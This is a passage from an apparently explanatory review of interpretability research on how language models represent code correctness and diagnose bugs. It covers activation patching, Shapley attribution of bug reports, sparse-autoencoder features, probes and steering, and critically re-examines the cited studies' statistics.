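In the second task, each model wrote unit tests with three checks per function, each comparing the function's return value with an expected value. With aligned cues, about 78% to 90% of the checks passed. The pass rate fell by 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points when the cue changed and by 30.3 to 43.9 points when the code changed. In 18% to 42% of the checks, the expected value matched the cue, and in 9% to 23% it matched neither the cue nor the code.

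Up to 15% of the checks used an input for which the cue and the code agree, so they pass without revealing the conflict. A test that `mean([0, 4, 8])` equals 4 has the same flaw, because it passes even with the faulty loop.

The study counts a check as correct if it matches what the code does, but a programmer looking for bugs wants checks that match what the code should do. If `mean` has a bug and returns the wrong value for `[2, 4, 6]`, a model that follows the function's name writes a check that the result is 4, and the check exposes the bug by failing.

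The model makes a mistake if it relies on the function's name when asked what the code returns, and this could also prevent a diagnosis. If the name leads the model to predict that the faulty `mean` returns 4, the function appears to return the intended result, and only the user's report indicates that anything is wrong.

### Following the conflict through the layers

To find where the conflict affects the answer, Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching. They copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from one prompt in a pair to the other, and measured the change with a recovery score. They did this in both directions for all 90 pairs on each of four models, a total of 720 runs.

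Recovery was high at the edited text and at the last position, where the model produces its answer. A few tokens in between also mattered. The researchers call an in-between token a carrier token if its recovery reaches at least 0.3 in some layer.

| Position | Layer where recovery typically peaks | Median best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
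| Last position | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

In the even/odd example, copying Qwen's states from the run with "odd" into the run with "even" gave high recovery at the edited word in the early layers, then at the `0` in the code, and finally at the last token.

The experiment's design almost entirely explains the scores near 1. The two prompts differ only in the edited word, so copying its vector from the source run before any other position has used it has the same effect as replacing the word. The rest of the run then matches the source run, so the recovery must be 1. Pairs with two separate edits are an exception, because copying the vector for only one edit may not recover the whole difference.

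Copying the last position's vector after the last layer also has to give a recovery of 1. The researchers report each position's best layer, which selects these nearly certain values. Choosing the maximum also favours small overshoots such as 1.01.

Earlier work treats the late peak the same way. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and called the strong effect just before the answer "unsurprising". *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* likewise describes the effect as expected, because the model produces its prediction at that point.

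Meng and colleagues considered it a discovery that states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, affect the model's answer. Adding noise to the name lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at that token recovered 8.7 of those points.

The token `0` is the same in both prompts, yet copying its state from one to the other shifts the answer. So by the middle layers, the model's state at a piece of unchanged code depends on the comment above it. Carrier tokens like this one are informative because the design doesn't guarantee that they exist. An attention head could have copied the information straight from the comment to the last position.

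The researchers counted 2,640 carrier tokens, an average of 3.67 per run. The median was one, and a minority of runs had many. The median recovery was 0.52, but this figure is inflated because the threshold excluded every token below 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or lowering it to 0.2 left the overall pattern similar.

The unit tests hint at what carrier tokens contain. The researchers gave the model its own test, cut off before the expected value, as in `assert compute(4) ==`, and traced the value that came next. Recovery peaked around layers 8 to 10 at carrier tokens in the original prompt, around layers 11 to 13 at carrier tokens in the partly written test, and in the final layer at the last position.

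The model computes the states for the original prompt without access to later text, so a carrier token there can't hold the result of `compute(4)` unless the prompt already contains that call. It more likely holds something about what the function does, which the model later applies to the 4. The carrier tokens in the partly written test could hold either what the function does or the result.

The state at `0` has at least two possible explanations. The comment might lead the model to represent `n % 2 == 0` as a test for odd numbers. Or the model might store a copy of the comment's meaning at that position and keep the code's meaning elsewhere.

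If the state at `0` keeps both the code's meaning and the comment's, a later layer can still compare them, but if the comment has overwritten the code's meaning, the model can no longer detect the mismatch from that state. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because copying the state would shift the answer in both.

### What might settle the conflict

The residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs, so the experiment doesn't identify which heads move the information. Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest path patching as a next step. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing the residual stream first, then smaller components, and finally the paths between them.

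*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) extends this work to misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Building on earlier work by Gupta and colleagues, it lists seven attention heads in layers 13 to 18 of a Gemma model, four "readers" and three "writers". The test uses questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but gets wrong with it. The researchers replace the heads' activations at the answer position with those from the run without the hint, and count how often the correct answer returns. Three random sets of heads from the same layers serve as a control.

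A similar test could begin at the carrier tokens in the even/odd example, but it would probably have to include groups of heads. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined how Gemma-3-27B passes information about a rhyme to the end of a line. Replacing the output of any single head there had no measurable effect. Replacing the outputs of five heads together had about three-quarters of the effect of replacing the entire residual stream at that token.

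Even a full list of these heads would omit part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle the person, but not those that make the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for a country. Similarly, swapping "even" for "odd" can't reveal how the model divides 4 by 2.

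We also don't know what rule the models use when the cue and the code disagree. They follow neither one consistently, since they gave the correct output in 33% to 64% of the conflicts. Each source may add to the logit margin, with the larger contribution determining the answer. Or the model may first check whether the sources agree and treat them differently if they don't. Kamath and colleagues found heads that make such a comparison for simple facts and sums.

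The three versions of each function aren't enough to distinguish these rules, because they fill only three cells of the crossed design that would test them. Suppose the margins for `True` over `False` are:

| | Code has `== 0` | Code has `== 1` |
|---|---|---|
| Comment has "even" | 5 | 1 |
| Comment has "odd" | −1 | Not tested |

In this invented example, changing the comment lowers the margin by 6, and changing the code lowers it by 4. If the effects add up, the fourth version, which changes both, should have a margin of 5 − 6 − 4 = −5. A very different value would mean that the comment's effect depends on the code. Running the fourth version would be easy and would show which kind of rule to look for inside the model.

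### Which parts of a real report change the fix

The functions in that experiment are a few lines long, and no user has reported a bug in them. Ehsani and colleagues studied 319 real bugs from public software projects, 248 in Python from SWE-bench Verified and 71 in Java from Multi-SWE-bench. They kept only bugs that can be fixed by changing one function. They gave the model that function and the bug report, but it still had to find the faulty lines.

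The researchers divided each bug report into up to six sections. Every report had a description of the bug. Some also had steps to reproduce it, the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour, version information or additional details. The researchers removed different combinations of sections and asked the model for a new fix each time. They then used CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code, to measure how much each new fix differed from the fix based on the full report.

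They used Shapley values to divide the change among the sections. A section's Shapley value is the change from removing it, averaged over every order of removing the sections. Suppose a report on `mean` has only a description and a version number. Removing the description changes the fix by 0.5, removing the version number changes it by 0.1, and removing both changes it by 0.8.

```
description: (0.5 + (0.8 − 0.1)) / 2 = 0.6
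version:     (0.1 + (0.8 − 0.5)) / 2 = 0.2
```

The two values add up to the total change of 0.8, so the description has 75% of the influence and the version number 25%. A report with all six sections has 64 possible combinations of kept and removed sections. Ehsani and colleagues estimated the values with Kernel SHAP, ignored their signs, and scaled them to add up to 100 for each report.

They then compared successful and failed fixes using Cliff's delta. If we pick one successful fix and one failed fix at random, delta is the probability that the section had more influence on the successful one, minus the probability that it had less. A delta of 0 means no difference. A delta of 0.54 means the section had more influence on the successful fix in 77% of pairs, assuming no ties.

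| Model | Bugs fixed | Delta for description | Delta for version information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.2% | 0.54 | −0.53 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.7% | 0.50 | −0.42 |

In all three models, the description had more influence on successful fixes than on failed ones, and version information had more influence on failed ones. The second difference wasn't statistically significant for gpt-oss-20b. No other section showed a consistent difference. In one bug from jackson-databind, a Java library, some fields came back as null when the program should have skipped them. The correct fix adds a check for null, as the description suggests, but Claude 4 Sonnet left it out. The researchers use this case to illustrate how version numbers could distract a model.

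They also tested smaller parts of the reports with Qwen by removing individual sentences or pieces of code one at a time. In 117 bugs, several parts influenced the fix, a pattern more common among successes (odds ratio 2.07, where 1 would mean no association). In 138 bugs, the influence was concentrated in one part, which was more common among failures (odds ratio 0.40). Adjusting for bug difficulty barely changed the odds ratios, to 2.00 and 0.38.

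Success was also associated with influence from the description's sentences (1.42) and from stack traces (1.41), which list the function calls leading to an error. Influence from sentences about versions was associated with failure (0.61). Influence from test code was associated with success, but the researchers found this pattern in only five bugs.

For the remaining 64 bugs, removing any single part left the fix unchanged. The model may have needed only the faulty function, for example if it recognised the loop in `mean` as a familiar bug. Alternatively, the report may have contained the same clue twice, so removing either copy had no effect. Removing one part at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

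Experienced developers marked the most important sections in 100 of the reports. The rank correlation between their ratings and the model's influence scores averaged 0.60 for successful fixes and 0.34 for failed ones. This suggests that the influence scores reflect something relevant to debugging, although only one developer rated each report.

### Why influence doesn't explain success

If removing a section changes the fix, that section influenced the fix. But the link between a section's influence and the fix's success is only a correlation. A clear description may both make a bug easier to fix and give the description more influence. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a model that can't find a good fix might write a different one whenever anything in the prompt changes, even a version number.

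The scaling also gives a description all the influence when it is the only section in a report. If the bugs in such reports are easier to fix, descriptions will look more influential in successful cases for that reason alone. The comparison of sections doesn't adjust for the number of sections in a report.

A better test of whether version information causes failures would be to remove it and count how many more bugs the model fixes. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) takes this approach with surrounding code, varying how much the model gets and measuring success directly. In 116 of its comparisons, additional context improved the results or left them unchanged. In others it made them worse, for instance when related code that had nothing to do with the cause distracted the model from the bug. This supports the idea that irrelevant material can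 cause failures, but the paper doesn't test the version section of a bug report.

### Input influence and attention heads

Ehsani and colleagues use "attention" to mean input influence, which is how much the model's output changes when part of the prompt is missing. They state clearly that they don't examine attention heads. An attention weight describes how strongly one head at one position reads from an earlier position. Researchers can measure input influence without access to a model's internals, so the study could include Claude 4 Sonnet.

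The two measures can give quite different results. A head may attend strongly to a version number but copy nothing that affects the fix. A word can also influence the answer when no head at the last position attends to it. In the even/odd example, the word "odd" can affect the answer through the `0`, and a head at the last position might read only from the `0`. Removing "odd" would reveal this influence, which a search for heads attending from the last position to "odd" would miss.

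The same distinction applies to claims about tests. If steering shifts a model's attention weights towards test cases, the change is inside the model. If removing a test changes the fix, the test influenced the fix, but the information could have travelled through many different heads and MLPs.

### From toy functions to real reports

Abdelsalam and colleagues can link a change in the answer to a particular token and layer, but only in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and for short functions with conflicts they designed. They warn that their method may not transfer to larger programs, which rarely come in matching pairs with the same number of tokens. Ehsani and colleagues study the kind of report a programmer might send, but they examine only the models' inputs and outputs. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so their results may not apply to an assistant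 that works through a bug before answering.

The two studies also order their prompts differently, which limits how far the findings of one apply to the other. In the even/odd example, the comment comes before the code, so it can change how the model represents the code. Ehsani and colleagues put the faulty function before the report, so the states at the function's tokens can't depend on the report. The model can combine the two only at tokens in the report or later. If a programmer pastes the report first, the model could reach the same fix through a different internal process.

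Researchers could connect the studies by choosing a real bug where removing the description changes the fix, and editing one word of the description without changing the number of tokens. Two of the three models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, have public weights, so researchers could look for carrier tokens between that word and the point where the two fixes diverge. In the jackson-databind case, that point might be where the model begins the missing null check or continues without it.

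## Whether the model represents that code is wrong

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One of the roughly one million features in their smallest SAE responds to errors in code.

In a short Python session where a function takes the arguments `left` and `right` but returns `left + rihgt`, the feature became active at the misspelt name and stayed active almost continuously after it. It responded to the same slip in C and Scheme, but not to the words "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. It isn't limited to typos either, since it was also active on division by zero, adding a string to an integer, writing to a null pointer, and `repeat("hello", -1)`, a Python call to print a message −1 times.

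Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature influences the model's output by clamping it, which means holding its activation at a chosen value while the model runs.

| Code in the prompt | Feature held at | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct `add` function, called on 1 and 2 | 3 times its maximum | An invented error message |
| `add` with the misspelt name | −5 times its maximum | 3, as if the bug weren't there |
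| The same, followed by Python's marker for new input | −5 times its maximum | The function again, without the bug |

So changing the feature can change what the model writes, but these changes were drastic. The SAE sets low scores to zero, so the feature is never negative in a normal run, and the last two experiments put the model into a state it doesn't reach by itself. Shih and colleagues found on other tasks that steering this strong doesn't necessarily reproduce anything the model normally does. The last result also depended on the details of the prompt.

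Nearly all the errors that activate the feature would crash a program, so it could represent "an error message comes next" rather than "this code is wrong". The call `repeat("hello", -1)` is some evidence against this, because Python runs it without an error and prints nothing. None of the errors that Templeton and colleagues list is like the bug in `mean`, which lets the function run normally and return a plausible number. They suspect that many features represent different kinds of errors, and they don't claim that this one covers them all.

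Another feature in the same SAE is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on `bar` if the code for `bar` adds its arguments, but not if the code multiplies them. This feature could help a model represent what a function does, which the model has to compare with what the function should do to tell whether the code is wrong.

Later studies have looked for internal signs of "code correctness", a term that covers three different things. If a user asks for a function that averages a list, some state may indicate that the model's attempt will probably fail, even before it has written any code. If a user pastes in the faulty `mean`, some state may differ from the one a correct `mean` would produce. Some state may also represent the specific error, that the loop leaves out the first element. A model could have any one of these states without the others, and only the third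 could lead it to write "first" instead of "last".

### Predicting that the model's own code will fail

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Tahimic and Cheng, looked for features that predict failure in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers used 1,000 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt contained a description of the problem, three tests and a line introducing the solution, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of the program, so the features they found can't be responding to a bug in it.

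They used half of the problems to choose features. For each feature in each of the 26 layers, they calculated

```
t = (mean activation before failing programs
     − mean activation before passing programs) / standard error
```

using only non-zero activations. The best feature for predicting failure, in layer 19, had a t of 5.68. That is less impressive than it sounds, because it was the best of several hundred thousand candidates. If none of them had any connection with failure and their scores were independent, the best would still typically score above 4. The results on the problems they set aside for testing are therefore much more informative.

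There, the feature predicted failure with an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that it detects errors reliably. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that really fail, with recall, the share of failing programs that the feature flags. But the model passed only 29.9% of the problems, so most programs were failures to begin with. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 programs and imply these counts:

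| | Program failed | Program passed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature predicts failure | 268 | 113 |
| Feature predicts success | 4 | 3 |

The feature flagged 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 that passed. We can compare it with a rule that ignores the model's activations and always answers "incorrect":

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

feature:             precision 268/381 = 0.703, recall 268/272 = 0.985, F1 = 0.821
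always "incorrect":  precision 272/388 = 0.701, recall 272/272 = 1,     F1 = 0.824
```

The rule does slightly better than the feature. Flagging 98% of programs doesn't help a developer decide which ones to review.

AUROC is a fairer measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen passing one, so guessing gives 0.5 no matter how many programs fail. The feature's AUROC was about 0.6, which suggests a weak signal.

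The base rate also undermines some of the paper's other conclusions. Because a feature chosen to predict success had an F1 of only 0.504, the researchers infer that the model represents incorrect code but not correct code. But always answering "correct" would give 0.460, so this feature beat its baseline by more than the failure feature did, and the two features had similar AUROCs. The failure feature's F1 also rose as high as 0.986 when they increased the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. They take this as a sign of robustness, but more random programs probably fail more often, and that alone would raise the score. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, which passed 38.4% of the problems, the failure feature had an F1 of 0.772, only slightly above the 0.762 from always answering "incorrect".

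A plain probe detected a much stronger signal in another model. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and the model solved 40.1% of them at the first attempt. Di Cicco trained a linear classifier to predict whether the model's code would be correct from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, again before the model had written anything. The classifier's AUROC was 0.881 on tasks it hadn't seen.

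Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the classifier might only be measuring length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then predicted each of the 2,560 numbers in the residual stream from the prompt's length, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the classifier on what was left. The AUROC fell only to 0.842.

This shows that the signal reflects more than prompt length, but it could still reflect task difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco doesn't report how well the classifier separates successes from failures among tasks of equal difficulty. He also stopped each attempt after 1,024 tokens, so some may have failed only because the task needed a long answer. A signal of difficulty would help a user decide whether to trust the model's code, but it wouldn't reveal a bug like the one in `mean`, because averaging a list is easy.

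The same experiment suggests that predicting failure is very different from debugging. When an attempt failed, the model got its code back with the error output and an instruction to fix it. It fixed 14 of the 266 failing programs on the first try and only 20 after four. Di Cicco had hoped to compare the internal states behind successful and unsuccessful repairs, but 14 successes were too few.

### What steering and removal changed

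Predicting failure doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Tahimic and Cheng picked another feature, this time by subtracting the share of failing programs on which each feature was active from the share of passing programs on which it was active. The feature with the largest difference, 0.221, was in layer 16. They added its direction to the residual stream to steer the model towards correct code.

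Steering fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the passing ones. In the reconstructed test set, that is 11 programs fixed and 17 broken, so the model solved six fewer problems. At least one fix was a real improvement. A function meant to count the characters in a string had returned zero for every character, and the steered model wrote a loop that counted them.

The researchers report that steering towards correct code fixes significantly more programs than no steering. This is easy to achieve because the model always chose its most likely token, so without steering it would write the same failing programs again and fix none. A later result suggests that almost any disturbance fixes a few programs. When the researchers removed the direction of an unrelated feature from the model, 5.5% of the failing programs began to pass, which is more than with steering towards correct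 code.

They also tried to steer the model towards incorrect code with a feature from layer 25. This took a strength of 287, about ten times what they used for correct code, and the model responded by repeating the digit 8. They acknowledge that their method failed to find a useful feature for incorrect code.

### More attention to the tests

Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changed attention in the layer where they applied it. They added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to each part of the prompt, across all heads. Steering towards correct code raised the tests' share of attention by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. The problem description's share fell in both cases. They conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to tests instead of descriptions, and they recommend that programmers put more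 effort into test examples than into detailed descriptions.

The measurements don't support that conclusion. They show how steering changes attention, and the steering that increased attention to the tests also broke more programs than it fixed. The two measurements come from different layers and very different steering strengths, and one was taken when the model was about to write a string of 8s. A direct test would compare attention to the tests between unsteered runs that succeed and those that fail, or remove the tests from the prompt and count how many more programs fail.

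Tests may well affect how a model debugs `mean`, because a line such as `assert mean([2, 4, 6]) == 4` states the correct result, which the code doesn't state. But the tests in this experiment described a program the model hadn't written yet, so the results don't show how a model compares a test with existing code.

### Removing correctness or removing code

The removal test produced the paper's largest effect. To remove a feature with direction d, Tahimic and Cheng changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along d. If d is (1, 0), for example, a component that used to add (3, 4) now adds (0, 4).

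Removing the direction for correct code broke 83.6% of the programs that had passed, while removing the direction for an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. The researchers conclude that the direction for correct code is necessary for generating code. This seems right, but being necessary for generating code is different from being necessary for correctness. After the removal, the model produced comments or empty strings instead of working programs. The comments were relevant to the task, so the model had kept some information about the problem.

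Removing a direction would also have this effect if the direction helped the model begin a function at all, since an empty answer fails every test. The feature mostly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, which fits this explanation too. To check whether the direction represents correctness instead, a researcher could count how many of the broken answers are valid Python that returns the wrong result. If the direction represents correctness, the model should still write functions, but worse ones. A researcher could also ask the altered model to write a function with a deliberate bug. If it can't do that either, the failures come from losing the ability to write code and have little to do with correctness.

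### Graph statistics for each line of code

Features from a single prompt token can't show where in a program the model goes wrong. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built an attribution graph for each line that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote. It used MBPP problems in Python and translated them for Java and C++.

They reduced each graph to a list of numbers without interpreting its features. These numbers included how many features are active, how much influence comes from error nodes, how densely the nodes are connected, and how many features each layer contributes. The list also included the probability of the model's top token and the entropy of its output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the candidate tokens. A classifier made of decision trees then predicted from these numbers whether the line was correct.

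| Tested on | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Java | 62.2 | 68.1 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| C++ | 57.1 | 59.3 | 72.2 | 59.1 |

The figures are AUROCs, where guessing scores 50. The competing methods use the model's output probabilities or changes in its activations as it writes. Within one language, the graph statistics clearly outperform them. Across languages, most of the advantage disappears, and a classifier trained on Python does worse on C++ than the best competing method. These numbers are hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' description of the errors as "universal structural pathologies".

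Even within one language, the classifier isn't accurate enough to locate incorrect lines. To catch 95% of them in Python, it would also have to flag 78% of the correct lines.

The labels are a bigger concern. He and colleagues had GPT-4o mark each line as correct or incorrect, with the instruction that once a line violates the task, every later line counts as incorrect too. Under this rule, `mean` would get these labels:

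| Line | Label |
|---|---|
| `total = 0` | Correct |
| `for i in range(1, len(xs)):` | Incorrect |
| `total += xs[i]` | Incorrect |
| `return total / len(xs)` | Incorrect |

The last two lines are the same in a correct version of the function. The rule also makes later lines more likely to be labeled incorrect. Graphs for later lines cover more tokens, so they probably have more active features, and the classifier could do well by estimating how far into the program a line is. The AUROC in Python rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs got longer. The researchers see this as evidence that their method works well on complex tasks, but a classifier that relied on line position could produce the same increase. They don't report how well the line number alone predicts the labels.

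The comparison also lacks a simple probe on the raw activations. Di Cicco's results suggest that such a probe could be a strong baseline, and it would take far less compute than tracing a graph for every line. Without it, we can't tell whether the graph's structure adds any information beyond what the activations contain.

He and colleagues also claim that the graphs capture the cause of the errors, and their evidence is one worked case. The model was writing a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range from `low` to `high`. The loop runs while `low <= high`. When the middle element is too large, the code should set `high = mid - 1`, but the model wrote `high = mid`. If the list is [5] and the target is 3, `low`, `mid` and `high` are all 0, so this line changes nothing and the loop never ends.

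The researchers traced the line to a feature in the middle layers that they call "greedy matching". When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`, so the feature influenced the choice in this program. They mention other successes from boosting features, but don't say how many programs they tried, how many they failed to correct, or what happens when they suppress other features from the same layers. Removing an unrelated direction fixed 5.5% of Gemma's failing programs in the SAE study, so a single correction isn't strong evidence that they had found the cause.

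### Recognising a bug in code the model reads

A programmer who asks about `mean` already has the code, so the more relevant experiments put a finished program in the prompt. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of four models on correct and incorrect programs for the same task. They used the difference to find a direction for correctness. Ranking programs along this direction worked better than ranking them by the models' output probabilities or stated confidence.

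One way to find such a direction is to subtract the average state for incorrect programs from the average state for correct ones, as in steering. For example, if each state had two numbers, and correct programs averaged (3, 1) and incorrect ones (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). A new program scores higher the further its state lies along that direction, so a program at (2.5, 4) would score higher than one at (1.5, 0).

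One of the test programs has a bug much like the one in `mean`. The task is to add up the odd values at even positions in a list, counting from 0, but the loop begins at position 1, so it visits the odd positions instead. The direction ranked the correct solution above this one. But the programs also differ in style, since the incorrect one uses a loop and the correct one fits on a single line. The direction could be responding to style, or to anything else that tends to distinguish a benchmark's official solutions from a model's failed attempts.

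*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) followed this up with the same four models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. It tested 576 combinations of method, prompt wording, position in the text, data and model. No single combination was best. One of the two methods for calculating the direction did better on both benchmarks, but the best wording, position and model differed between them. In the earlier study, the best accuracy at picking the correct program ranged from 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing among four candidates.

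They then made pairs of programs that differ only in the bug by making one small change to a correct solution, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b` or one constant with another. The bug in `mean` could come from a change like this. If differences in style had been obscuring a direction for correctness, these pairs should have produced a better direction.

On one benchmark, BigCodeBench, the direction learned from small edits separated the altered programs from the originals with high accuracy, but it didn't carry over to ranking programs that models had written for the same benchmark. The direction may respond to code that looks slightly unnatural after a mechanical change, and a model's own failed attempts need not look unnatural. Or different bugs may have different directions, so that one learned from small edits misses a wrong algorithm. These results are evidence against a single,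 general direction for "this code is wrong" in models of this size, or at least evidence that these methods can't find one.

### Java bugs and security flaws

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) fed pairs of faulty and corrected Java functions to GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They selected the SAE features that changed most between the two versions and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell faulty functions from corrected ones.

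| Source of the functions | Pairs | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java (real bugs) | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J (real bugs) | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval (inserted bugs) | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

Half of the functions are faulty, so always answering "faulty" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The result on HumanEval is no better than this baseline. The 0.89 is well above 0.67, but it comes from the smallest dataset, where the test set is a fifth of the functions, or about 36. Melo and colleagues report that their method outperformed three language models they had fine-tuned for the task. They also compared it with classifiers that use only how often each token occurs, which is a useful check on whether the features provide any information beyond the wording of the code.

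The individual features that Melo and colleagues describe look more like markers of certain kinds of code than markers of bugs. In one faulty function, the code adds a slash to a web address even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 feature is active at the bug, where the code joins parts of the address, but the corrected function joins strings in the same way. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect surface patterns, and they cite evidence that SAEs can produce interpretable-looking features even from models with random weights.

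In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B to classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions. The attention heads that differed most between the two groups concentrated their attention more when the model processed safe functions. The researchers call these heads "safety detectors" and propose that the model detects signs of safe code, such as an array bounds check, and answers "vulnerable" when it detects none.

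They tested the role of several components by ablation, on functions that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

| Ablated component | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 selected neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Head 2 in layer 0 is one of the five top-ranked safety detectors. If the model answers "vulnerable" whenever its safety detectors are inactive, disabling one should make it call safe code vulnerable. Instead, the model began to call more than a third of the vulnerable functions safe and hardly changed its answers on the safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no ablations of random heads or neurons, so we don't know how much of this effect is specific to the components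 they chose.

The model may also have been poor at the task. The percentages are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions it classified correctly, it recognised 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones. Its accuracy was then 65%, compared with 50% for always answering "safe". Such a model mostly answers "safe" by default, and removing a component that pushes it towards "vulnerable" would produce results like those in the table. In that case, its vulnerability neurons would be closer than its safety detectors to what is needed for a debugging answer.

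### Telling one bug from another

None of these studies directly tests whether the model represents which bug a function has, not just that it has one. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both misspelt names and division by zero, so it can't distinguish them by itself. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues created their faulty programs by applying 20 kinds of change. These kinds would make good labels for a probe that predicts the type of bug, but the researchers used the programs only to separate correct code from incorrect.

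Al Atiiq and colleagues come closest. They report that functions with concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, activate 70% more units than functions with memory bugs. They infer that the model uses different circuits for different flaws. But only nine functions had concurrency bugs. The counts are also in the tens of thousands, while the model's residual stream has 2,304 numbers per position, so they presumably add up units over many tokens. A longer function would then have a higher count regardless of its flaw.

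A better experiment would keep the length and wording almost constant. For `mean`, a researcher could combine two starting values for `total` with two loop headers and record what each version returns for [2, 4, 6]:

| | Loop over `range(len(xs))` | Loop over `range(1, len(xs))` |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | Correct, returns 4 | Skips the first element, returns 3.33 |
| `total = xs[0]` | Counts the first element twice, returns 4.67 | Correct, returns 4 |

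Each starting value and each loop header appears in one correct function and one faulty one, so neither line on its own shows whether there is a bug. A feature that represents "this code is wrong" should be active on both faulty versions and neither correct one, whereas a feature that only recognises loops starting at 1 would be active on one of each.

The two faulty versions could then show whether the model represents the particular bug. The prompt would have to leave out the user's report, because 3.33 or 4.67 could give the answer away. If some state represents which bug the code has, copying it from the version that counts the first element twice into the version that skips it should change the diagnosis from "skips" to "counts twice". The copy should not change the diagnosis if the state represents only that something is wrong.

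## How the diagnosis and fix are written, and whether they report how the bug was found

Even if a model represents the bug in `mean` internally, it still has to write the diagnosis and the corrected function one token at a time. Suppose its reply begins "The average is wrong because the loop skips the first element." The model may have identified the first element as the skipped one before it wrote "The", or only when it reached the word "first". In the latter case, a researcher would not find the diagnosis in the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

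### When the diagnosis becomes fixed

A simple way to start is to cut the reply off at several points, let the model finish it 100 times from each one, and count how often it still names the first element. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Reply so far | Continuations that name the first element |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| "The average is wrong because" | 91 |
| "The average is wrong because the loop skips the" | 99 |

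The diagnosis would then be predictable from the start, but that wouldn't show that the model had planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

Swapping internal states would be more informative. We could write a second prompt about a function that skips the last element instead of the first, with tokens that line up with those of the first prompt. After the model writes "the loop skips the" about the original function, we would replace its states at every prompt token with those from the second prompt and leave the states at the reply's tokens unchanged. If the next word is "last", the model was still reading the answer from the prompt. If it is "first", the states at the reply's tokens had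 already fixed the answer. Repeating the swap earlier in the reply would show roughly where the answer becomes fixed.

Nobody appears to have run this test on a debugging answer. The closest experiments concern poems and short programs.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line, but the attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

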